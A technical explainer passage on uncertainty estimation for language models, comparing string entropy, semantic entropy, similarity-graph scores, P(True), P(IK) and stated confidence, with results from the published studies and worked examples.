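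Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. Suppose a model can give only two answers to "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" It starts with "Mary" with probability 0.8 and then always adds "Shelley", or it answers "Byron" with probability 0.2. If each word is one token and we use natural logarithms:

- "Mary Shelley" has a log-probability of ln 0.8 + ln 1 = −0.22, or −0.11 per token.
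- "Byron" has a log-probability of ln 0.2 = −1.61, which is also its value per token.
- The entropy is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50.

If the two answers were equally likely, the entropy would be 0.69, the highest possible for two answers.

A real model can produce far too many strings to add up. Researchers therefore sample $M$ answers and average their negative log-probabilities:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p(s^{(m)} \mid x)$$

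Kuhn and colleagues point out that this estimate is difficult because improbable strings have very large negative logarithms and dominate the average.

The probability of an output can be a better sign of error than the spread of alternatives. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, compared measures for detecting errors in machine translation and speech recognition, using groups of separately trained models. They tested how well each measure picked out the worst outputs, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 100 is perfect. For translation from English to German, the length-normalised log-probability of the translation scored 46.6, while the average entropy of the model's choices at each token scored 29.9. Malinin and Gales explain that this entropy includes the probabilities of words the system did not use, which are a poor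 guide to the quality of the words it did use.

### One answer in several wordings

The probability of a string can be lower than the probability of its meaning, because other strings can express the same meaning. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy of these answers is 0.94. It would be the same if the second answer were "Rome", even though the total probability of answers that mean Paris would fall from 0.9 to 0.5.

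A right answer can have a low probability just because the model prefers other words for it. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about how to describe Addison, who practised for months before a driving test. The right answer, "devoted", had a probability of 0.04. When they replaced it with "dedicated", the probability rose to 0.94.

To reduce this effect, they translated each candidate into German and back to produce rewordings, then added up the probabilities. After the further training, this step reduced the calibration error on the harder multiple-choice questions from 14.4% to 12.2%. It requires a list of candidates to reword, so for free-form answers a detector has to group the sampled strings by meaning instead.

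### Longer answers and length normalisation

A second problem is that longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.81 and a ten-token answer 0.35. A detector that flags improbable strings would treat the longer answer as more likely to be wrong, even though the model gave every token the same probability. The average log-probability per token is −0.11 for both answers.

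Malinin and Gales argue for length normalisation because without it the uncertainties of long and short outputs are not comparable. It also worked better in their tests, where it raised the score of the log-probability, on the same scale from 0 to 100, from 30.7 to 46.6 for English-to-German translation and from 26.6 to 66.8 for recordings of meetings.

Kuhn and colleagues reply that length normalisation assumes uncertainty does not depend on length, which is only sometimes true. A translation has to be about as long as its source, so its length is little evidence of its quality. But TriviaQA's reference answers are usually a word or a short phrase, so a much longer output may well indicate greater uncertainty, and dividing by length removes that signal. In their experiments, normalisation had a large effect on CoQA, where the reference answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA.

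### Entropy in the three test cases

We can estimate the entropy over strings in the three test cases by treating each string's share of the ten samples as its probability. In the scattered guess, one date has a share of 0.3, another 0.2, and five others 0.1 each:

$$-(0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 5 \times 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 1.83$$

| Case | Answer | Entropy over strings |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered guess | Wrong | 1.83 |
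| Repeated error | Wrong | 0 |
| Varied wording | Right | 1.28 |

A threshold of 1 would flag the scattered guess, but it would also flag the right answer about *Frankenstein* and miss the wrong answer "Sydney". The AUROC is 0.5, no better than the AUROC from counting the different strings.

Length normalisation appears to help with the varied wording, but the result depends on how the model phrases its answers. If each word and each date is one token, the entropy per token is 0.40 for the varied wording and still 1.83 for the scattered guess. If the model had put the same dates in sentences such as "The bridge opened in 1887", each answer would have five tokens, and the scattered guess would score 0.37, lower than the right answer.

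Rewording and normalisation don't help detect the repeated error. Temperature scaling could make the probability of "Sydney" less extreme, but it would do the same to equally probable correct answers.

Malinin and Gales found a similar failure in a working system. When they gave French sentences to their English-to-German translation models, the models often copied the French into the output with high confidence. Length-normalised entropy was usually lower for the French sentences than for ordinary English ones. Its AUROC for detecting the French sentences was 0.22, far worse than chance.

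## Disagreement between repeated answers

When a model words the same right answer in several ways, entropy over strings is high even though the meaning doesn't change. Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy, which is computed over meanings instead. Their method samples several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, adds up the probabilities in each group and computes the entropy of the groups. It requires no labelled examples and no further training of the model.

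### Grouping answers by meaning

Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "The English novelist Mary Shelley" entails "Mary Shelley", but they go into separate groups because the shorter answer gives no nationality or profession and so doesn't entail the longer one.

A second, smaller language model, DeBERTa-large, tests whether one answer entails another. It was trained on natural language inference, the task of labeling sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The program puts the question in front of each answer, because "Paris" makes a claim only as a reply to a question such as "What is the capital of France?" It then runs the pair through DeBERTa in both orders and treats the answers as equivalent only if DeBERTa labels both orders as entailment.

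The first answer starts a group. The program compares each later answer with the first member of every existing group, then adds it to a matching group or starts a new one if none matches. Ten answers require at most 45 comparisons, and usually fewer because several answers share a meaning. According to Kuhn and colleagues, each comparison takes much less time than generating a single token with the main model, so most of the extra time goes to generating ten answers instead of one. Later researchers tried to avoid generating the extra answers by using probes that predict semantic entropy from the model's activations.

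Comparing an answer with only one member of a group assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. DeBERTa sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues found that this rarely caused problems. They also checked DeBERTa's judgements against 300 hand-labelled generations each from TriviaQA and CoQA. It was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA (95.3% in the paper's appendix). These answers came from sampling at moderate temperatures. At a temperature of 1.5, the language model often produced nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, and DeBERTa's accuracy on 100 judgements fell to 61%.

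### Computing the entropy

The probability of a meaning $c$ is the total probability of all the strings $s$ that express it:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Semantic entropy is the entropy of these totals:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

In the example of the French capital, the entropy over the strings "Paris" (0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) and "London" (0.1) was 0.94. "Paris" and "It's Paris" now form one group with a probability of 0.9, and the semantic entropy is

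$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.33$$

With "Rome" in place of "It's Paris", no answers would merge and it would stay at 0.94.

In practice, the program has only the answers it happened to sample, so it must estimate the entropy. The 2023 paper prints this estimator, in which $|C|$ is the number of distinct groups:

$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \log p(C_i \mid x)$$

With the numbers from the Paris example, the formula gives −(ln 0.9 + ln 0.1)/2, or 1.20. This can't be right, because the entropy of two groups is at most ln 2, or 0.69.

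The printed formula is wrong because it gives every group of answers equal weight. Entropy is the average of $-\log p(c \mid x)$ over answers drawn as the model produces them, so a group with a probability of 0.9 should count nine times as much as one with a probability of 0.1. If nine of ten sampled answers mean Paris and one means London, averaging over the ten answers gives (9 × 0.105 + 1 × 2.303)/10, which is 0.33 again.

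Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, identified the problem. A program can sample strings but not groups, so it must first estimate the probability of each group and then weight the groups by those probabilities. They report that this correction improved error detection over the estimator that Kuhn and colleagues had implemented. In their 2024 paper, Farquhar and colleagues also use a weighted sum:

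$$SE(x) \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} P(C_i \mid x) \log P(C_i \mid x), \qquad P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{p(C_i \mid x)}{\sum_{j} p(C_j \mid x)}$$

The division makes the group probabilities add up to one. Without it, a group's "probability" could exceed one, because the program uses length-normalised probabilities.

Farquhar and colleagues' text-only version, discrete semantic entropy, uses the share of sampled answers in each group as that group's probability. They found it performed about as well as the standard version.

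The 2023 results are still of some use despite the faulty estimator, because AUROC measures only how well the scores rank the answers, and scores with the wrong values can still rank most answers correctly.

### The 2023 experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested four sizes of OPT, a family of openly available language models, from 2.7 billion to 30 billion parameters. The models answered about 8,000 TriviaQA questions without a supporting passage and about 8,000 CoQA questions with one. For each question, the researchers marked one answer right or wrong and sampled a separate set of answers to compute the entropy. The table gives the AUROC for the largest model, with ten sampled answers per question.

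| Error score | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Length-normalised entropy over strings | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Grouping answers by meaning improved on string entropy by 0.03 or less. On CoQA, the gap almost disappeared when only exact matches with the reference counted as right. On TriviaQA, counting the different meanings did nearly as well as either entropy measure. The model gave an average of 3.89 different meanings in ten samples when its answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. On CoQA the averages were 1.77 and 1.27, so the count separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

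Semantic entropy had a much larger advantage over P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. But Kuhn and colleagues ran P(True) on a 30-billion-parameter model with ten worked examples in the prompt, while its inventors had used a 52-billion-parameter model with 20 examples.

Semantic entropy's advantage over string entropy grew with model size and the number of samples. With more samples, more of the answers repeat the same meaning in different words, and only semantic entropy groups these together. On CoQA, using more than ten samples did not significantly improve results.

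A sampling temperature of 0.5 best balanced diversity and accuracy on both datasets. At high temperatures on CoQA, string entropy outperformed semantic entropy, probably because DeBERTa could no longer group the nonsensical answers reliably.

### The 2024 experiments and confabulation

The 2024 paper narrowed the target to confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers. One test question was about the function of STARD10, a protein that transports lipids. LLaMA 2 Chat answered that it regulates a growth pathway, and in further samples that it organises the cell's skeleton, controls cell division or breaks down fats in the liver. Semantic entropy was high across these answers, as expected for a confabulation.

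Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2 Chat, Falcon Instruct and Mistral Instruct families. The questions came from five sets:

- TriviaQA
- SQuAD 1.1
- the short-answer version of Natural Questions
- BioASQ, on the life sciences
- SVAMP, which contains simple arithmetic problems in words

They used 400 test questions from each set and withheld all passages, because models that could read them made too few errors to study. The models had to reply in one brief sentence, and the answers averaged 96 characters. They sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1 to compute the entropy, and treated another, sampled at 0.1, as the model's best answer. They tested for entailment with GPT-3.5 instead of DeBERTa.

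The table shows the mean AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

| Error score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Length-normalised entropy over strings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy was also stable, averaging between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve with size, so Farquhar and colleagues expect it to become more competitive in very capable models. They also adapted semantic entropy to paragraphs by splitting them into claims.

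The advantage over string entropy was 0.10, several times larger than in 2023. One likely reason is that a sentence can be worded in many more ways than a name, so there are more duplicates to merge. The two papers also used different models, temperatures and marking rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

Grouping by meaning can introduce its own errors. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 Chat sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in separate groups. As a result, semantic entropy flagged a correct answer that string entropy did not. Whether the two answers should count as the same depends on how precise an answer the person asking wants.

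### Measuring similarity instead of forming groups

A simpler way to measure disagreement is to count shared words. Lexical similarity, which Kuhn and colleagues used as a baseline, is the average word overlap between pairs of sampled answers. It requires neither token probabilities nor a second language model. But "Mary Shelley" and "The author is Mary Shelley" overlap only in part even though they give the same answer, while "The bridge opened in 1887" and "The bridge opened in 1901" share most of their words even though they contradict each other.

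Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, kept the comparison of meanings but dropped the strict division into groups, because two answers can partly agree. For example, "Olympia" and "Greece" partly agree as answers to the question of which city had Zeus as its patron god. The paper measures the similarity $w_{jk}$ between answers $j$ and $k$ as DeBERTa's probability of entailment, averaged over both directions. The answers form a graph in which every pair has a link of strength $w_{jk}$.

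The simplest of their scores adds up the strengths of each answer's links to get its degree, counting its link to itself. For $m$ answers, the degree of answer $j$ and the uncertainty of the whole set are

$$d_j = \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_{jk}, \qquad U = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{j=1}^{m} d_j$$

$U$ is the average dissimilarity between answers. In the scattered guess, if identical dates have a similarity of 1 and different dates 0, the degrees for the seven dates add up to 3² + 2² + 5 × 1² = 18, so $U$ is 1 − 18/100 = 0.82. When all ten answers agree, $U$ is 0. Another of their scores uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the graph to compute a continuous version of the number of groups. A third places the answers in a space and measures how far they lie from the centre.

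The degree also gives each answer its own confidence, $d_j/m$, whereas semantic entropy gives the question a single score. In the scattered guess, "1887" gets 0.3 and "1906" gets 0.1. Lin, Trivedi and Sun report that these separate confidences were typically better than a single score at predicting whether an individual answer was right, although the difference was negligible with LLaMA 2.

They evaluated the scores by rejecting the most uncertain questions first and averaging the accuracy of the remaining answers over all rejection rates. The table gives that average as a percentage, for scores computed from 20 sampled answers per question.

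| Basis for rejection | TriviaQA, LLaMA | TriviaQA, LLaMA 2 | Natural Questions, LLaMA 2 | CoQA, LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 61.2 | 76.2 | 44.1 | 78.7 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 78.8 | 91.4 | 57.6 | 83.7 |
| Lexical similarity | 80.3 | 91.7 | 61.9 | 89.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 79.2 | 94.0 | 62.4 | 89.3 |
| Degree | 85.3 | 93.1 | 63.4 | 90.2 |
| Perfect ranking | 87.0 | 96.5 | 77.6 | 96.9 |

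The graph score, which does not use token probabilities, did best in three of the four columns. The three graph scores performed about equally well, and the choice of similarity measure mattered more. Entailment worked better than a measure that treated answers as similar whenever they did not contradict each other. When asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating, one model produced answers such as "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". These do not contradict each other, so the contradiction-based measure treated the model as fairly certain.

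Lexical similarity performed close to semantic entropy in most columns and slightly better in one. This suggests that much of the signal comes from sampling several answers, and less from how a detector compares them. Entropy and graph scores also share most of their calculations, so a program that has compared every pair of answers for one score can compute the others from the same results. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) combines them into one score for this reason.

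### Finding the answers that sampling misses

Ordinary sampling finds alternative answers only by chance. If a model answers "London" with probability 0.1 and gives one other answer the rest of the time, ten samples will not include "London" about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). In those cases, the estimated entropy will be zero.

Aichberger and colleagues steer the sampling towards answers that differ in meaning. Their program starts from one answer and uses the entailment model to find the tokens that most affect the answer's meaning. For example, replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" in "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity" changes the claim, while replacing "proposed" with "introduced" changes little. The program substitutes a token that would alter the meaning and is reasonably likely under the language model, then has the model complete the answer.

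Steering produces unusual answers more often than the model would on its own. To correct for this, the program weights each answer by $p/q$, where $p$ is its probability under the model and $q$ is its probability under the steered procedure. An answer that steering makes five times as common counts one fifth as much. Aichberger and colleagues report that the method outperformed existing methods on question answering and required the least computation.

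Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, reduced the number of samples needed. Their Bayesian estimator takes more samples for harder questions and matched the AUROC of Farquhar and colleagues' method with 59% of the samples.

### Semantic entropy in the three test cases

We can apply the discrete version to the three invented cases by treating each group's share of the ten answers as its probability.

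| Case | Answer | Entropy over strings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered guess | Wrong | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| Repeated error | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Varied wording | Right | 1.28 | 0 |

Grouping answers by meaning doesn't change the score of the scattered guess, because its seven dates all have different meanings. The four wordings of "Mary Shelley" form one group, which removes the false alarm. The ten answers of "Sydney" also form one group, so the repeated error gets the same score as the right answer. One of the two pairs of wrong and right answers is in the correct order and the other is tied, so the AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

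Improving the grouping further cannot break that tie, because the samples agree in both cases. Steering the sampling would not help much either. It might produce "Canberra", but if the model gives that answer a very low probability, the weighting makes it count for almost nothing.

### How much the repeated error matters

Lin, Trivedi and Sun acknowledge that their scores may miss factual errors that come from the training data. In a University of Oxford news release (2024), Farquhar said of the method he helped develop, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He added that the most dangerous failures occur when a system does something bad confidently and systematically.

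Farquhar and colleagues reply that consistent errors have different causes from confabulations and need different methods, so grouping them all as hallucinations is unhelpful. Their experiments counted every wrong answer, including consistent ones, so they regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. However, a user who wants to know whether an answer is true needs to catch both kinds of error.

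Farquhar and colleagues also argue that confabulations are a principal category of error, because semantic entropy outperformed the classifier trained on activations, which can in principle detect any kind of error. This evidence is indirect, since a simple classifier trained on a few hundred examples could have done worse for other reasons. They also withheld the passages to induce confabulations, so confabulations may make up a smaller share of errors in ordinary use.

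Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted repeated errors directly. They took a model's most probable answer to each question and, if it was wrong, sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. If all 16 answers meant the same thing, they called the error self-consistent. They tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these made up a larger share of the total. The models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for newer ones.

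Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on the two kinds of error separately, combining wrong answers of each kind with an equal number of right answers. Semantic entropy had the following AUROC on each kind.

| Model | SciQ, repeated errors | SciQ, inconsistent errors | TriviaQA, repeated errors | TriviaQA, inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
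| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The low scores on repeated errors are an almost inevitable result of how Tan and colleagues selected those errors. They used the same two-way entailment test that semantic entropy uses, so nearly all of the errors have an entropy close to zero. The right answers did not have to pass that test, and some of them varied between samples. Those answers have higher entropy than the repeated errors and so are rated more likely to be wrong, which explains the scores below 0.5.

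The average log-probability per token doesn't depend on that test, but it also did badly on repeated errors, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.63, compared with 0.65 to 0.86 on inconsistent ones. Probes trained on the models' activations did better on repeated errors but also lost accuracy.

A detector's overall AUROC therefore depends on the mix of errors in the test. For a fixed set of right answers, it is the average of the AUROCs for repeated and inconsistent errors, weighted by how common each kind is. With Qwen2.5 7B's figures for TriviaQA, semantic entropy would score about 0.87 if a tenth of the errors were repeated and 0.68 if half were. If larger models mainly eliminate inconsistent errors, the same detector will appear to get worse as the models improve.

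Different models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Comparing answers from two models could therefore expose many errors that repeated sampling from one model misses. Part of the difference may be that the Llama model is five times as large and answers more questions correctly.

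## Asking the model whether its answer is right

A detector that compares a model's sampled answers finds no sign of error when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Another approach is to ask the model, in a second prompt, whether its answer is true. The model may call a wrong answer false even if that answer is its most probable reply to the original question, so self-evaluation might catch some errors that sampling misses.

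The idea of asking a model whether its answer is right came from research on honesty in AI systems. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, uses "honesty" to cover several properties, including truthfulness, calibration and self-knowledge. A system must be able to estimate its uncertainty to report it honestly, so Kadavath and colleagues tested that ability. Lin, Hilton and Evans, who had written TruthfulQA the year before, had a similar aim in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022). They call a model honest if it can communicate in ordinary language everything it represents internally. If such a model were misinformed, it could communicate this to people, who could then act on it.

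### P(True): judging a proposed answer

Kadavath and colleagues tested four models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. In all but one brief experiment, the models had been trained to continue text but had no further training on human feedback.

The model first answers a question. A second prompt repeats the question, gives the answer under the heading "Proposed Answer", and asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)", so a detector can use 1 − P(True) as its error score. Because the labels are fixed, the model can't divide its probability among several wordings of the same verdict.

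They first tried this format on answers from multiple-choice tests, pairing each correct option with a random wrong one. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, where it was overconfident.

Models were worse at judging their own answers, probably because a model already assigns a fairly high probability to the wrong answers it produces. Models of every size were better at sorting right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. Without worked examples from the same task, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%.

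The tests on models' own answers covered TriviaQA, arithmetic, math word problems, short Python programs and LAMBADA, a set of story passages with a missing word. Adding 20 worked examples to the prompt mainly improved calibration and had less effect on AUROC. The examples came from the same test set, so they may have helped by showing the model how often such answers were right.

Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also improved results on all the short-answer tasks, but it helped less with programs and worked solutions to math problems. In one example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The samples are "Thomas Jefferson" (twice), "James Monroe", "John Adams" and "George Washington", and the model must judge "James Monroe". Seeing the samples also makes P(True) partly a measure of disagreement among them, since the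 model can compare them.

The largest model's answers were far more likely to be right when their P(True) was above 0.5 than they were overall, and this gap grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues take this as evidence that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. They show the AUROC and calibration of P(True) only in charts. In Farquhar and colleagues' later tests on other models, P(True) ranked answers less well than semantic entropy did.

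### P(IK): predicting success before answering

P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is estimated from the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues added a second output to the model, called a value head, which gives this estimate as a single probability after the last token of the question. They trained the head and the rest of the model together.

For each TriviaQA question, they sampled 30 answers at a temperature of 1 and marked them. If 20 were right, the training data included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". Training minimises the cross-entropy, which for this question is

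$$L(p) = -20 \ln p - 10 \ln (1-p)$$

If 20 of the 30 sampled answers to a question are correct, the loss is lowest when the head's prediction $p$ is 20/30, so the head learns to predict the share of samples that are correct. The target depends on accuracy, not agreement, so if the model gives the wrong answer "Sydney" all 30 times, the target is zero.

The table gives results for the largest model. AUROC here is the probability that a question the model usually answers correctly gets a higher P(IK) than one it doesn't. The Brier score is the average squared difference between P(IK) and a label of 1 or 0. A lower Brier score is better, and a constant P(IK) of 0.5 would score 0.25.

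| Test questions | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

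The four training tasks were those in the first four rows, so the word problems were new to the model in both cases.

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its values were poorly calibrated. On story completion, both its ranking and its calibration were poor. Its Brier score there was worse than a constant 0.5 would get, because it gave low values to nearly all the passages. Trivia questions can teach the head which features tend to go with a right answer, but not how often the model succeeds at a different task. Training on story completion corrected the values for that task. On the word problems, training on four tasks improved calibration overall but made P(IK) overconfident instead of underconfident.

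P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the training questions came without supporting passages. The largest model had a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Placing a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%.

### Knowledge or difficulty?

Kadavath and colleagues raise the possibility that P(IK) measures how hard a question is in general, rather than whether a particular model can answer it. To test this, they trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different text. Model A got four passes through a high-quality dataset, while model B got one pass through it, along with a larger amount of lower-quality text from the web. They then looked at the TriviaQA questions that only one of the two answered correctly.

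| TriviaQA questions | Mean P(IK) from model A | Mean P(IK) from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 650 that A alone answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that B alone answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each of the two models had a higher average P(IK) on the questions it got right, though only by about six percentage points. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should have had higher averages on the same set of questions.

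In a second experiment, each model was trained to predict the other's success as well as its own. B predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.872, while A predicted B's success with an AUROC of 0.846. For A's success, both models scored 0.863, so A had no advantage in predicting itself. Most of what P(IK) measured was therefore common to the two models. This could be the general difficulty of the questions, but the models had also been trained on some of the same text, so they had probably learned many of the same facts.

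A model doesn't need to inspect its own knowledge to predict whether it will answer correctly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a model uses one mechanism to recognize whether it knows of a person or thing and separate ones to retrieve facts about it. A familiar name could therefore raise the model's confidence even if it doesn't know the fact being asked about.

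### Confidence stated in words or numbers

A model can also state its confidence in its reply, for example "90%" or "highly likely". A user can read this directly, without access to token probabilities.

Lin and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. They had it answer about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems and labelled each answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem. These labels were sometimes misleading. For instance, if GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong, this method would give even "10 × 10 = 100" a low confidence.

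They then tested the model on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". The table gives Brier scores as percentages.

| Source of the confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Number stated by the trained model | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Probability of the answer | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 33.7 | 11.7 |
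| The same number every time | 34.1 | 15.3 |

Stated confidence did best on questions with several right answers. On such questions, the probability of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is right, because the model may divide its probability among many correct numbers. On multiplication and division, however, stated confidence did worse than both kinds of probability and no better than giving every answer the same confidence.

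Lin and colleagues also checked whether the model had simply learned to be less confident about large numbers. They built a predictor from the number of digits, the operation and the number format. The model's stated confidence beat this predictor by 5 points on multiplication and division but by only 0.7 points on questions with several answers, so these cues could account for much of the model's result on questions with several answers.

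Later models could state their confidence without special training. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five chat models on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ and all of TruthfulQA. They asked for an answer with a probability from 0 to 1, or for several guesses with a probability for each. For comparison, they sampled ten answers and used the share that agreed with the most common one as the confidence. The table gives expected calibration error, but the paper describes squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so its figures may not be comparable with those of Guo and colleagues.

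| Model and source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, agreement among samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| ChatGPT, P(True) estimated from samples | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| ChatGPT, stated with one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| ChatGPT, stated with four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, agreement among samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, stated with one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
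| GPT-4, stated with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Asking for four guesses usually improved calibration, perhaps because it made the model divide its confidence among alternatives. Asking it to reason step by step did not help. The results were weaker for Claude 1 and mixed for Llama 2.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They tested five models on eight sets of questions, most of which required reasoning. Stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, whether or not the answer was right. It had an average AUROC of 0.51 and an average calibration error of 52% for GPT-3, compared with 0.63 and 18% for GPT-4.

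The two papers disagree partly because they used different tasks. A model that always states about 90% confidence looks well calibrated on trivia if it gets 90% of the questions right, but badly calibrated on law if it gets half of them wrong. In one of Xiong and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 answered 93.6% of mathematical word problems correctly and stated 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error was only 6.4%, but its confidence was no help in telling wrong answers from right ones because it was the same for both.

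Comparing samples worked better in their tests than asking the model for its confidence. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, its stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.564 over five datasets. Agreement among five samples had an average of 0.730 but took about five times as much computation. The gain was much larger on mathematical word problems (0.548 to 0.927) than on professional law (0.522 to 0.656).

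In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) extended stated confidence to paragraphs by training Llama 2 to include a confidence level with individual claims.

### Human feedback and calibration

The chat models in these tests were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's replies and the training makes replies like the preferred ones more probable. Tian and colleagues explain that this encourages a model to concentrate its probability on the preferred answer, whereas calibration requires probabilities that match how often answers are right. They compared Llama 2 70B before and after such training and found that its probabilities were generally less well calibrated afterwards.

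A model can lose calibration without losing knowledge. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before training on human feedback and 74.0% after.

Kadavath and colleagues found that temperature scaling, with a single temperature of 2.5, largely fixed the calibration of their own human-feedback model on three tests. When a question has two options, this scaling lowers a probability of 0.99 to about 0.86. They warn that more intensive training might distort probabilities in ways that temperature can't correct.

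Users of a closed model often can't see or rescale its probabilities. The stated confidence that Tian and colleagues studied gave them a partial substitute. Developers can also go back to the model as it was before post-training. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses this earlier version to correct the post-trained model's confidence without changing its parameters.

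### Training models to judge their own knowledge

Developers also train models with automatic rewards for right answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that a reward for correctness alone does nothing to lower the model's confidence in a wrong answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a remedy that Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025. The model gives both an answer and a confidence $q$, and the reward depends on both. One suitable penalty is the squared error of the Brier score. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is

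$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

The expected penalty is lowest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals the probability $p$ that its answer is right, so overstating confidence lowers the model's expected reward. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 90% gives an expected penalty of 0.57, while stating 30% gives 0.21.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained small open models on TriviaQA. They asked the model each question and, in a separate prompt, whether it knew the answer. Their method created many variants of the model by randomly changing its parameters, scored each variant, and moved the parameters towards the variants that scored best. A variant earned one point for a right answer and one for correctly saying whether it knew the answer.

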